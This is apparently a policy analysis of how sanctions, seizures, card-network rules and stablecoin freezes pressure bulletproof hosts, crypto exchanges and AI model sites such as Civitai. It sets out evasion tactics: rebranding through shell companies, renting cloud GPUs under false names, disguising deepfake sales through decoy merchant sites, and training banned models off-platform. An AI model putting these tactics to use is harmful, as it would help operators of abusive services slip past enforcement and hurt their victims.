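| July 1, 2025 | The Treasury lists Aeza. Hours later, a Serbian company called Smart Digital Ideas appears in the European address registry |
| July 2 | Aeza starts moving address blocks to Smart Digital Ideas |
| July 3–4 | Hypercore, a new British company, appears and receives a block |
| July 20 | Aeza's blocks start moving to Hypercore's own network, which already has over 2,100 addresses |
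| November 19 | The United States and Britain list Hypercore, and the Treasury also lists the Serbian company |
| February 6, 2026 | Hypercore's blocks start moving to NetCrafters, an Estonian company |

Aeza had a new company, Hypercore, within a day, and the governments took about four and a half months to sanction it. In the same round, they listed Aeza's new director, Maksim Makarov, his colleague Ilya Zakirov and a front company in Uzbekistan, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) shows that malicious activity on Aeza-linked networks rose over the following month.

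Aeza also grew. The digital-rights group Qurium examined its address records a year after the first sanctions, in *Sanctioned, Still Connected*. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026, Aeza International and NetCrafters together used more than 137,000, and eleven legal entities held over two-thirds of them, according to SecurityLab's *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Some of the growth came before the sanctions, and the study doesn't show that every address serves criminals. But Aeza could hardly have become 21 times larger if it had lost most of its suppliers.

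Media Land, another host in St Petersburg, fared worse. Its director, Alexander Volosovik, had sold hosting under the name Yalishanda since about 2010. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Volosovik, Media Land and several associates on November 19, 2025, the same day as Hypercore. Britain's National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* that the listings would make it harder for customers to "plan, launch and monetise criminal schemes". Malicious activity on Media Land's network fell sharply in December from an unusually high level in November, and Recorded Future thinks the sanctions may have contributed.

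The Russian authorities did more lasting damage. In late April 2026 a customer complained on a criminal forum that one of Volosovik's services had been down for days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471 then found an April 30 court record showing that a Moscow court had put Volosovik under house arrest in a payment fraud case. Regular customers left the business, which had survived a leak of its internal data a year earlier but depended heavily on one person whom the Russian authorities could detain at any time.

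### Seizing servers and domain names

Hosts can prepare for sanctions if they see them coming. Stark Industries, a British-registered hosting company used for much Russian-linked hacking, began moving IP addresses and registering new companies before the EU sanctioned it in May 2025. Recorded Future (2025) found that Stark took a new name nine days after the sanctions and passed its assets to a Dutch company.

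Police can make it harder for a host to move its servers by seizing them. On November 12, 2025, Dutch police seized the infrastructure of a host that had come up in more than 80 cybercrime investigations. The police didn't name it, but CrazyRDP's website, servers and communication channels all went offline, and Recorded Future saw malicious activity on its networks stop completely. Police can only do this when the servers are in a country that will cooperate. CrazyRDP's were in the Netherlands, but most of Media Land's were presumably in Russia.

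Seizing a domain name does much less. In October 2026 the FBI seized the domain of Virtualine's main website, virtualine.net. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Virtualine had received almost one-fifth of the illicit payments to bulletproof hosts tracked in 2026 by TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm. A Russian drug market supplied 44% of Virtualine's direct payments and a sextortion scheme another 17%. Yet TRM described Virtualine as disrupted but not shut down. When prosecutors announced the seizure, they said Virtualine was still hosting a site where customers bought sexual images of children and adults.

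In March 2026 Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who had attracted an official request. It would move their servers to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch them back on, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). If customers pay extra for the plan, pressure makes staying online more expensive but not impossible. Prices would be a good measure of the damage sanctions do, but Recorded Future and Qurium measured addresses and malicious activity instead.

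Sanctions on First VPN Service in July 2026 extended the approach to a seller of virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN should be easier to replace than a host, because a customer who loses a VPN still has the server behind it.

### More hosts, and smaller ones

Intel 471 concludes that the hosting market has fragmented. A few long-lived hosts, including Yalishanda and ccweb, used to lead it. Yalishanda has collapsed, and ccweb stopped selling openly after changing its infrastructure in mid-2025, for reasons that remain unclear. Newer hosts are competing for their customers. Silent Push similarly describes a worldwide surge in providers and says they have become more resistant to takedowns.

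Customers may be worse off with small hosts. They can't sue a host that disappears with their money, so they rely on its reputation, and a new host has none. Small hosts can also lack backup network connections. Global-Data System, for example, sent the traffic for all 11 of its address blocks through aurologic, so a single decision in Germany could have cut it off. At least two of the hosts that Recorded Future tracked in 2025, DolphinHost and Silent Connection, were active for only two or three months.

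But operating only briefly also protects hosts from sanctions. If sanctioning a new company takes four and a half months, as it did with Hypercore, a host that lasts three months will have closed before officials finish. Its operators can start again under another name, with customers who already know how to reach them. After each restart, investigators have another set of companies and addresses to connect to the same people.

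Rivals are hard to count for the same reason. Prosecutors say that Virtualine also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech. Counting each name as a separate business would give six hosts instead of one, so some of the apparent fragmentation may be rebranding. Intel 471's finding that Yalishanda's customers left is better evidence of fragmentation, because it shows a leading host losing business and not just changing its name.

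Fragmentation has probably made individual hosts less reliable without making hosting scarce. It also strengthens the case for pressing the upstream networks, which are fewer and bigger. About 70% of the high-risk hosts on Recorded Future's list relied on aurologic. But upstream networks can be replaced too. When the British company DataCamp dropped Aeza in 2024, Aeza moved to aurologic. If aurologic also dropped Aeza, about half of Aeza's address blocks would lose their connection, but if it found new carriers for 90% of those, it would lose only about 5% of its addresses (0.5 × 0.1). The damage would be greater if many hosts had to find a new carrier in the same week and the remaining carriers knew why those hosts were looking.

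### Garantex, Grinex and a rouble token

Crypto exchanges let customers swap one cryptocurrency for another or for ordinary money. In April 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, an exchange that operated mainly from Moscow, for handling money from ransomware gangs and drug markets. Garantex stayed open, and US prosecutors later said it began changing its cryptocurrency addresses daily so that American exchanges would not recognise its payments.

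Those prosecutors put Garantex's total transactions from April 2019 at $96 billion or more. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that over $60 billion of transactions came after the sanctions. Together, the figures imply about $1 billion a month in the three years before the sanctions and $1.7 billion a month in the three years after. The two estimates may not count transactions in the same way, and the sanctions came just after Russia invaded Ukraine, when many Russians lost access to foreign banks and needed another way to move money. Still, if the sanctions had cut Garantex off from most of its business, its transactions would have fallen.

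In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized the domain names and servers of the crypto exchange Garantex. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, froze about $28 million that Garantex held, and Garantex suspended trading. But its replacement, Grinex, had been registered in Kyrgyzstan since December 2024 and soon took over Garantex's customers and their balances.

Grinex repaid those customers in A7A5, a new token tied to the rouble. The Kyrgyz company Old Vector issued the token, which was backed by deposits in a sanctioned Russian state bank. Tether had been able to freeze Garantex's dollars because it controls its own token, but no Western company could freeze A7A5. According to the British government, $9.3 billion of A7A5 moved through a dedicated exchange in its first four months. That is about $2.3 billion a month, more than Garantex's average, although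 the same money can pass through an exchange many times.

The next round of sanctions covered more of the network. In August 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Grinex, Old Vector, the payments company behind A7A5 and several Garantex executives. Britain followed within a week, and in October the EU banned transactions in A7A5. By January 2026 Elliptic had counted about $100 billion of A7A5 transfers in total, but daily transfers had fallen from a peak of over $1.5 billion to around $500 million. In April 2026 Grinex said it was suspending operations after a theft of about $14 million, which it blamed on Western intelligence agencies.

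RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine* argues that sanctions have too often targeted single companies instead of the network connecting them. The fall in A7A5 transfers fits that argument, because it came after governments had sanctioned the exchange, the issuer and the payments company together. An exchange is also more vulnerable to sanctions than a hosting firm. Aeza's addresses work as long as one upstream provider carries its traffic, but a rouble token is useful abroad only if people will exchange dollars or dollar stablecoins for it, and sanctions can deter them.

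Exchanges and money launderers also use ordinary suppliers. In June 2026, American prosecutors seized a cloud computing account that held the back-end systems of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione's crypto businesses, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*. These businesses had helped criminals avoid banks, but they still relied on a cloud provider within a court's jurisdiction.

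### Could a bulletproof host sell AI compute?

The hosts that governments have sanctioned mainly sell ordinary servers and internet addresses. A malware control panel runs on a cheap virtual server, and its owner loses little if police seize it. An AI server is a much bigger investment. Eight H100s cost around $240,000 at $30,000 each, not counting the rest of the server. Rented out all year at $2.60 an hour each, they bring in about $182,000, so recovering the cost of the chips alone takes about 16 months.

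A host that expected to lose its chips after 90 days would have to charge about $13.90 an hour per chip to recover their cost. Few customers would pay that, since it is over five times the market price. But Aeza's record suggests that hosts can keep their equipment after losing a company. If a host in a tolerant country thinks it has a one-in-three chance each year of losing the server for good, its expected loss is $80,000 a year, which adds $1.14 to the hourly price of each chip. A two-day fine-tune on all eight chips would then cost about $1,440 instead of $1,000, and many customers with something to hide would accept that price.

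Such a host would still have to get the chips, and in Russia it would have to buy smuggled ones at a markup. Electricity is a problem only for large clusters. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, which would attract no attention in a data centre, while the 32,500 H100s needed for a frontier training run would draw about 40 megawatts before cooling. It is therefore very unlikely that a host could sell frontier-scale compute in secret, but one that rented out a few dozen chips could probably make money.

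A host can also avoid buying chips by renting them from a legitimate cloud provider under a false name and reselling the time. It would lose very little if the provider found out and closed the account.

Most developers wouldn't need a bulletproof host. Customers pay these hosts to ignore complaints, and a training run generates none because nobody outside can see it. A developer who wants to hide needs a supplier that doesn't ask for identification, and some bulletproof hosts advertise that too. CrazyRDP promised its customers no identity checks and no logs.

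The evidence from these hosts also overstates how hard it would be to pressure most AI clouds. Aeza and Virtualine attracted customers by ignoring the authorities, so they would have lost their business if they had given in. A small cloud provider in Texas or Singapore has far more to lose by refusing, and would probably drop a listed developer the same day.

A public service that makes sexual deepfakes is different because its victims do complain. Its owner could cheaply put the website on a bulletproof host and rent the AI chips from an ordinary cloud under another name. The complaints would go to the host, which would ignore them, while the cloud provider would see only a customer generating images.

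## Card networks against Civitai, Steam and itch.io

The owner of a deepfake service can hide its website and chips behind other companies, but its customers still have to pay, and most people in the West pay online by card. The Visa and Mastercard networks carry most of those payments. In 2025 payment companies pushed two AI model sites and two game shops into changing what they offered, although no court had ordered the changes.

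### How a card payment works

Suppose someone buys a $10 game online. The shop, which card companies call the merchant, sends the card details to a payment processor such as Stripe. The processor passes them to the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank checks the account and approves or refuses the payment, usually within seconds. If Stripe charges its standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the merchant later receives $9.41.

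Mastercard's customers in this chain are the banks, and most merchants never deal with it. It controls merchants through the acquiring bank. The rulebook Mastercard (2025) issued in June makes that bank responsible for ensuring that its merchants follow the rules, and for any failure to do so. The bank must monitor its merchants continuously and may not help them avoid detection by spreading their sales over several accounts.

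Mastercard also requires platforms that sell other people's work to check regularly that all their sales are legal, ethical and within its rules. Those rules can therefore affect a developer who sells a game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, even though four contracts may separate the developer from Mastercard. The developer has a contract with Valve, which owns Steam. Valve has one with a processor, the processor with an acquiring bank, and the bank with Mastercard.

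### Rule 5.12.7 and the penalties behind it

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 forbids any transaction that is illegal or that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage Mastercard's goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks. The rule's examples are products that are "patently offensive" and lack serious artistic value, such as images of nonconsensual sex or bestiality, and any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable. A lawful product can therefore break the rule, and a merchant has no reliable way to find out beforehand whether it does.

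Mastercard can charge the acquiring bank $200,000 for each offending merchant. It can instead charge $2,500 a day from the first day of the offence, but only if the bank has clear and convincing evidence that the offence began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. Eighty days at the daily rate comes to $200,000, so banks pay less if they catch problems early. If the notice arrived 20 days after the offence began, the bank would owe $50,000 for those days. A bank that reacts slowly or receives several notices may also have to pay for an audit by a firm Mastercard chooses.

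Banks can pass these fines on to the merchant, according to LegitScript, which screens merchants for payment firms. Merchants who break the rules also go into a database of merchants whose accounts banks have closed in the past five years. Other banks check it before accepting a new customer, so a listing can hurt a small business more than a fine.

Banks and processors class some types of business, such as adult sites, as high risk, even when the merchant has broken no rule. These merchants usually pay higher fees and often have to leave part of their income with the bank as a reserve. Many processors won't take them at all. Mastercard lets adult sites accept its cards but requires them to confirm the age and consent of everyone who appears in their content.

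The bank faces the same choice as the banks that dropped charities. If it keeps 0.3% of card sales, a merchant with $1 million a year in card sales earns it $3,000, and a 1.5% chance of a $200,000 charge would cancel that out. The bank can close the account, but it can also tell the merchant to remove whatever Mastercard might object to. Asking for removals costs the bank almost nothing, so it has little reason to check whether Mastercard would actually object.

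### How Civitai lost its card service

Most models on Civitai are free to download. The company earns money from memberships and "Buzz", a currency that users spend to generate images on the site. According to Civitai (2025), its payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose their services. Civitai didn't name the processors, and its account is the only source for what they demanded.

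Civitai made partial concessions in April. It banned content depicting incest, self-harm, hypnosis, bodily excretions and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) reports that Civitai put the processors' new categories into effect within hours, rather than the weeks its old system would have taken, because it had recently installed image-checking software that its staff could adjust themselves.

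Civitai lost its card processor despite the concessions. It announced the coming cutoff in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), and blamed payment firms that label generative AI "high risk", especially where users can make sexual content. The processor left on May 22, a day early and without warning, and users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card.

Some users asked why Civitai didn't now reverse the April bans. It replied that specialist processors, which accept riskier merchants, would not begin talks without the bans. On May 22 it announced that it would also remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the company had to do this that same week for the talks to continue. The new ban covered harmless pictures as well as sexual ones. It also covered fan art of film characters such as Indiana Jones, because the actor's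 face is recognisable.

Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. But that law concerns intimate images published without consent, while Civitai's ban also covered images that were not intimate, such as those of a fully clothed Indiana Jones. The payment companies' demands probably explain why the ban was so broad.

On July 11, Civitai's rival Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted models, tools and posts involving pornography or real celebrities. 404 Media reported that Tensor.Art too was under pressure from payment processors. By mid-2026 it had split into a site without sexual content and a separate paid site called TensorHub.

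On October 13, 2025, Civitai began taking cards again through Stripe, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content. It had expected to go about a month without card payments, but the gap lasted almost five. On the main site, it relied on substitutes such as gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

That is one of the few public figures for how a payment cut-off affects an AI company, but it is imperfect. Some people may have left because of the content bans, and Civitai blocked its British users in July. It had also urged people to stock up on Buzz and buy annual memberships before the cut-off, so some had no need to buy anything in September. Losing card service alone probably reduced the number of buyers by less than half. The figure also measures the number of buyers, not how much they spent,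 and the most committed users may have kept spending heavily.

Civitai has since made further concessions. In October 2025 its main address, civitai.com, still carried sexual content. In April 2026 Civitai moved its full catalogue, including sexual content, to civitai.red, which accepted only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's sales page. Civitai's own updates, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), confirm that both addresses were active in November 2026 and that civitai.com blocked sexual images. New visitors to civitai.com therefore now see the version that card companies will accept.

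### Steam and itch.io in July 2025

The campaign against the game shops began with *No Mercy*, a game about sexual violence and incest that its developer withdrew from Steam in April 2025 after protests in several countries. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, was among the protesters. On July 11 it published an open letter asking the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop processing payments for Steam, itch.io and any other shop that sold games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse.

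Within a week Valve had added a rule to its developer guidelines banning content that could violate the standards of Steam's payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers, particularly "certain kinds of adult only content". The tracking site SteamDB recorded dozens of games disappearing around July 16, many of them about incest. Steam has well over 100,000 games, so even a few hundred removals would have been less than 1% of them.

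Itch.io, a much smaller shop popular with independent developers, went much further, announcing on July 24 that it had hidden all adult works from its search and browsing pages. This affected about 20,000 games, comics and books, according to press reports. Some were about abuse, but others were romances or autobiographical works by gay and transgender authors, which Collective Shout had not complained about. Itch.io said it had to act urgently to protect its ability to pay all its creators, and would review the hidden works afterwards.

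Many players blamed Mastercard and Visa. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against them, and organised groups filled the companies' phone lines with complaints. Even 404 Media, which had exposed the use of Civitai's models for sexual images of real people, objected in *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*.

On August 1 Mastercard denied responsibility. It wrote in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game site, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve gave Kotaku (2025) a different account the same day. It said Mastercard had refused to talk to Valve directly but had talked to the processors and their acquiring banks. According to Valve, when it told the processors that its policy was to sell any legal game, they rejected this and cited Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's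 brand.

Both statements could be true. If Mastercard only reminded the banks of the rule, the banks and processors could have decided themselves what to restrict. However, Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with a rule that also forbids lawful ones whenever Mastercard considers them bad for its brand. Stripe told itch.io that it could not support sexually explicit work because of restrictions from its banking partners. The processors blamed the banks and the network, and the network denied having asked for anything, so a shop that wants to appeal has nobody to appeal to.

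The letter may also get more credit than it deserves. Valve later disclosed that a bank working with PayPal had stopped handling Steam payments in early July, which cut off PayPal for Steam customers in many smaller currencies. The bank did this before Collective Shout published its letter, although the group had been complaining about Steam for months.

Itch.io began listing free adult works again on July 31, a week after hiding them. Paid adult works stayed hidden while it looked for a payment processor that would accept them. Valve kept its new rule and did not say it would restore the games it had removed.

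### Why the platforms responded differently

Valve gave in over a small part of its catalogue, itch.io hid more than the campaigners had asked for, and Civitai lost its card service because it would not remove everything the processors objected to. These responses make sense if each company compared the income from the disputed content with the income it could lose by keeping that content.

Suppose a shop sells $10 million of goods a year, $8 million of it by card. If the disputed games bring in $50,000 and keeping them creates a 1% chance of losing a year's card sales, the expected loss is $80,000, so the shop should remove them. Now suppose the disputed content brings in $6 million and the shop is certain to lose card payments if it keeps it. If the shop can win back 47% of its card sales by other means (the share of buyers Civitai still had in September), refusing costs $4.24 million and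 obeying costs $6 million, so it should refuse. Card companies can therefore easily get rid of content that matters little to a business, but have much more trouble with content the business depends on.

Itch.io responded as it did largely because it lacked time and information. It had no quick way to tell which of some 20,000 works a bank might dislike, so it hid them all. Valve has far more staff and could be selective. Civitai had software that could enforce a ban on a new category the same day, which made narrow bans easy. A platform that can sort its content quickly has less need to remove lawful work, but it is also easier to pressure into banning one more category.

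Vague rules helped the payment companies get more concessions than they could have listed in advance. Civitai could not tell how much would satisfy its processor, and if its account of the January ultimatum is right, the April bans could not have satisfied it. But deterrence depends on a promise to spare those who comply, and vague rules weaken that promise. Civitai had made unpopular concessions and lost card payments anyway. By October it was saying that it had "decided to stop asking" for permission, and it was planning software that would let anyone run their own Civitai, so that no payment processor could shut them all down. A year later civitai.com and civitai.red still shared their model files, so the company had not yet carried out much of that plan.

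Private companies made the threats in these cases, and in the games case Collective Shout, a campaign group with no legal powers, helped to provoke them. Officials noticed how well this worked. The 47 attorneys general wrote to the card companies about deepfake tools in August 2025, a month after Collective Shout's letter. Federal policy was shifting in the opposite direction, as President Trump had signed an order that August against cutting off lawful customers.

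### What disappeared and what stayed

All four platforms stayed in business. The table compares what they withdrew with what people could still get.

| Platform | Removed or hidden | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Models and images of real people; several categories of sexual and violent content | Other sexual content, on a separate site; tools for making new models |
| Tensor.Art | Pornographic and celebrity models, at first "temporarily" | A separate paid site |
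| Steam | Dozens of games | Most other adult games |
| itch.io | About 20,000 adult works hidden from search | Free adult works, listed again after a week |

Removal from a shop mattered a great deal for the games. A developer who can't sell a game loses the income from it, and few players will look for a game they have never heard of. AI models depend less on any one site, and users had copied thousands of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face within two months.

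The tools for making such models hardly changed. Civitai restricted its free Buzz to images without sexual content, but still let users spend it on training LoRAs, the type of add-on file that made up most of the banned models. It classed training as "SFW infrastructure work" (SFW means safe for work), whatever images the finished file might later be used to make. In November 2026 its training service supported a wide range of base models, including Chroma. The month before, Civitai had stopped checking the captions on users' training pictures, though it still checked the word that activates the finished model. A user could therefore train a file on Civitai and use it on their own computer to make images that the site forbids.

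Payment companies have little reason to object to charges for training a model. A sexual picture of a celebrity on a page that takes Mastercard can embarrass Mastercard, but an hour of training looks the same on a card statement whatever the result, and nobody sees the result until later, usually on a site with no connection to the payment. Pressure meant to protect a brand therefore removes what the public can see, which is only part of what makes a model dangerous. A model that helps people break into computers has no offensive pictures on its page, so it might never attract a card network's attention.

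### Why the pressure needs a sale

Rule 5.12.7 applies to transactions. A developer who gives a model away submits none, so a bank has no payment to refuse and no account to close. Chroma's developer takes donations through Ko-fi, which pays them out through PayPal or Stripe, and those companies could stop the payouts. But the project also had other backers and took cryptocurrency. Anthracite's sponsors provided chips directly. If card donations make up 10% of a project's support, cutting them off completely would remove at most 10% of it.

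Developers also use cards to rent chips and pay for storage. The rule does little to stop these purchases, because it covers what merchants sell, and computing time is lawful and inoffensive. A card network could stop them only by pressing cloud providers to check what their customers do with the chips, which the providers can judge better than the network can.

Free models can still be exposed to pressure from payment companies through the site that hosts them. Most people who made models of celebrities for Civitai had no dealings with its payment processor, but they lost their pages because Civitai sold Buzz and memberships on the same site. A model hub is vulnerable if it earns most of its income from card payments. Hugging Face charges some users by card, but it now belongs to Nvidia, which makes its money selling chips to large companies that don't pay by card. Losing card service would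 cost the group very little.

The AI businesses most exposed to pressure from card networks are the websites the attorneys general had in mind, which charge the public to turn photographs into sexual images. They constantly need new customers, many of them casual, who expect to pay in a few seconds. They also sell the kind of image that Mastercard's rule gives as an example, so a bank that learns what they do has no reason to hesitate before dropping them. Many therefore disguise the sale, for instance by sending buyers through a second website that appears to sell something harmless. The acquiring bank then sees an ordinary merchant until someone makes a test purchase and reports it.

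## Cryptocurrency as a way around payment cut-offs

Civitai can sell sexual content on its cryptocurrency-only site because the site takes no card payments that Visa, Mastercard or the acquiring bank could refuse. But most cryptocurrency payments depend on other companies, which governments can pressure.

### How a payment works

A person who wants to spend $20 in a stablecoin usually starts at an exchange such as Coinbase, which checks their identity and sells them the tokens. They move the tokens to a wallet, an app that holds the secret key needed to spend them. At checkout, the shop's crypto processor displays an amount and an address, which works like an account number. The wallet uses the key to sign a transfer to that address. Usually within seconds or minutes, a network of computers adds the transfer to the blockchain, a public record of every payment.

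The processor waits for that confirmation and then sends the money to the shop. Documentation from Vendure, which makes software for online shops, lists the payment stages that one processor, NOWPayments, reports. The payment can expire or fail at several points, and the shop's software completes the order only when the status reaches "finished". If the shop wants dollars, it or the processor sells the tokens at an exchange.

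| Company | What it controls | What people can do if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Swapping ordinary money for cryptocurrency, and back | Use another exchange or trade privately |
| App store | Whether a wallet is easy to install on a phone | Use a wallet on a computer |
| Merchant's processor | The checkout, and often the conversion to dollars | Use another processor, or pay the merchant directly |
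| Stablecoin issuer | Whether tokens at an address can move | Use bitcoin or another coin that has no issuer |

App stores have the least power over cryptocurrency users. Apple removed a popular bitcoin wallet from its store in February 2014 and let it back in that July, but the users' coins stayed on the blockchain throughout. Exchanges matter much more, because landlords, employees and most cloud providers expect ordinary money. When Coinbase suspended WikiLeaks in 2018, the group could still receive bitcoin, but Fortune (2018) predicted that it would have a much harder time converting it to dollars.

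### WikiLeaks after 2010

WikiLeaks was the first well-known organisation to turn to bitcoin after payment companies cut it off. PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Western Union and Bank of America stopped handling its payments in December 2010, soon after it began publishing American diplomatic cables. It started accepting bitcoin about six months later.

Bitcoin replaced almost none of the lost money at first. In the next 13 months WikiLeaks received about 3,050 bitcoins, then worth about $18,000, according to Blockworks' *WikiLeaks’ crypto wakes up as Assange awaits extradition verdict*. In 2010 its main fundraiser, Germany's Wau Holland Foundation, collected nearly $900,000 through PayPal and $960,000 by bank transfer, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Without Credit Card Donations, WikiLeaks Facing Funding Crisis* (2011). The bitcoin donations came to about 1% of those two sums combined.

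WikiLeaks said the cut-off destroyed 95% of its revenue. Donations through the foundation did fall by about that much, from over €1.3 million in 2010 to €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012, according to Computerworld, but the cut-off can't explain the whole drop. Donors could still send bank transfers in 2011, yet the foundation's total income for WikiLeaks that year was about $194,000, a fifth of what transfers alone had brought in the year before. Donations also kept falling in 2012, although card payments resumed that July through a French company. Public interest had probably faded after the four big releases of 2010. The cut-off still came at a costly time, because the foundation had received more than $138,000 through PayPal in the first four days of December 2010.

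Bitcoin's price later rose so much that the 3,050 bitcoins from those early gifts would have been worth about $157 million in early 2024, but by then WikiLeaks held only about three. It had sent several large sums to BitPay, a company that handles bitcoin payments, according to a researcher cited in The Daily Beast's *Where Did WikiLeaks’ $25 Million Bitcoin Fortune Go?*. WikiLeaks therefore still relied on an intermediary. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which had collected donations for WikiLeaks since 2012, concluded in late 2017 that the card companies and PayPal had ended their blockade.

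### Pornhub and Civitai

Pornhub accepted cryptocurrency for years before it lost card payments. In 2018, when subscribers could still pay by card, fewer than 1% of purchases were in cryptocurrency, according to *Less Than 1 Percent of Pornhub Subscribers Are Paying With Crypto* (2018). Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to Pornhub in December 2020, after a newspaper column about videos of rape on the site. Within a week, Pornhub was selling its $9.99 monthly membership only for cryptocurrency, TechSpot reported.

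Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, doesn't appear to have published how many subscribers switched. The best available figure comes from projections it showed potential investors in 2021, which *Inside Pornhub's finances* (Saacks, 2023) describes. The card ban lowered MindGeek's expected 2022 earnings by as much as 40%, but the company still expected an operating margin of almost 30%, higher than Facebook's parent company achieved that year.

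MindGeek could absorb the lost subscription revenue because its largest source of revenue was advertising, and Visa and Mastercard were still processing advertisers' payments in January 2022 (Patriquin, 2022, *Despite consumer payments bans, credit-card companies still process Pornhub ad buys*). The ban was harder on the performers who sold videos through the site. Input reported that they had to hope their regular customers would learn to use cryptocurrency.

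Civitai lost card payments for everything it sold, so its experience is a better guide to what a small AI company would face. In May 2025 it expected to accept major cryptocurrencies within days and bank transfers a week later, and said it had "months of runway". By September it had 53% fewer buyers. Besides gift cards and other cryptocurrency payments, it had tried ZKP2P, a service that lets people buy stablecoins through ordinary payment apps. Civitai didn't say how many people used each substitute, so at most 47% of buyers stayed by using cryptocurrency, and the true share was probably much lower.

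The survival of Civitai's cryptocurrency-only site doesn't prove that such a site can pay for itself. Civitai also earns money from civitai.com and has backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* points out.

### Why small customers drop out and large donors don't

Most people have never paid for anything with cryptocurrency. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, 7% of adults had held or used it in the past year, but only about 1% had used it to buy something or make a payment. Those shares have probably grown since, and people can learn to pay this way. MEXC, a crypto exchange and so an interested party, cites Federal Reserve data in which the most common reason for paying with cryptocurrency was that the recipient preferred it. This fits the idea that some customers will switch if a seller accepts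 nothing else.

Fees are another obstacle for small buyers. MEXC says adult businesses can pay under 1% in cryptocurrency, compared with 12–19% at card processors that specialise in risky merchants. But a network's transfer fee is often about the same whether someone sends $10 or $10,000. In a support thread for forum software, *[XB] Payment Provider*, someone whose payment had failed learned that sending such a small sum in bitcoin would cost more than 10% of the amount.

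According to the same thread, NOWPayments didn't support the forum software's standard way of charging members automatically. A card subscription renews unless the customer cancels it, but many cryptocurrency customers have to pay again each month. If 10% of them forget or don't bother each time, fewer than 30% will be left after a year, even if nobody decides to leave.

Price swings affect the recipient most. A project that collects $10,000 in bitcoin and waits a month to pay its cloud bill may have $8,000 or $12,000 by then. A stablecoin avoids this, but its issuer can freeze it.

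These costs matter far less for a single large payment. A newcomer who spends an hour setting up an account and a wallet, and values that hour at $20, doubles the cost of a $20 membership. The same hour adds 0.02% to the cost of a $100,000 gift. A wealthy donor or an investor can also pay someone else to handle the transfer.

WikiLeaks had relied on small donors. Its average donation in 2010 was about $35, and WL Central's *Wau Holland Foundation submits annual report on Wikileaks donations* (2011) gives the largest as €3,500. Covering Chroma's estimated $210,000 compute bill would take 6,000 gifts of $35. If only the 7% of those donors who already had cryptocurrency gave, the project would raise $14,700. One rich supporter could cover the whole bill in a single transfer. Most of WikiLeaks' later bitcoin income also came from large transfers, with two providing about 29 of the roughly 35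 bitcoins it received between April 2019 and early 2024.

Small payments may become easier. According to Fortune (2026), Coinbase announced a system in May 2025 that lets AI agents pay for online services in stablecoins, and a year later Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, launched wallets that let agents spend USDC within preset rules. Software that pays by itself could handle monthly renewals, but it would also make people more dependent on stablecoin issuers.

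### How often issuers freeze tokens

Two companies, Circle and Tether, issue most of the stablecoins in use. Their coins, USDC and USDT, accounted for $31.6 trillion of the $33 trillion in stablecoin transactions in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Transactions Rose to Record $33 Trillion in 2025* (2026). This makes the two companies a chokepoint much like Visa and Mastercard.

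Each stablecoin runs on a program that records how many tokens each address holds, and the issuer can tell that program to freeze an address. The owner can still see the tokens but can't send them. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, says that Tether can also unfreeze an address or destroy its tokens, and that most freezes begin with a request from law enforcement. Circle can freeze tokens but can't destroy them on its own, according to Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting*.

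Tether uses this power far more often than Circle. From 2023 to 2025, Tether blocked 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion, while Circle blocked 372 holding $109 million, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. Tether's pace has since increased, from $1.26 billion frozen in 2025 to over $2.24 billion in the 12 months covered by EMM Legal's mid-2026 guide, *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*. In April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses, bringing its all-time total to more than $4.4 billion, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*.

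An issuer can block an address but not its owner, so someone who expects a freeze can avoid it by moving the tokens or swapping them for bitcoin first. Range's *Onchain enforcement* found that issuers had blocked only 32 of the 88 stablecoin addresses on the US sanctions list, though some of the rest may have been empty.

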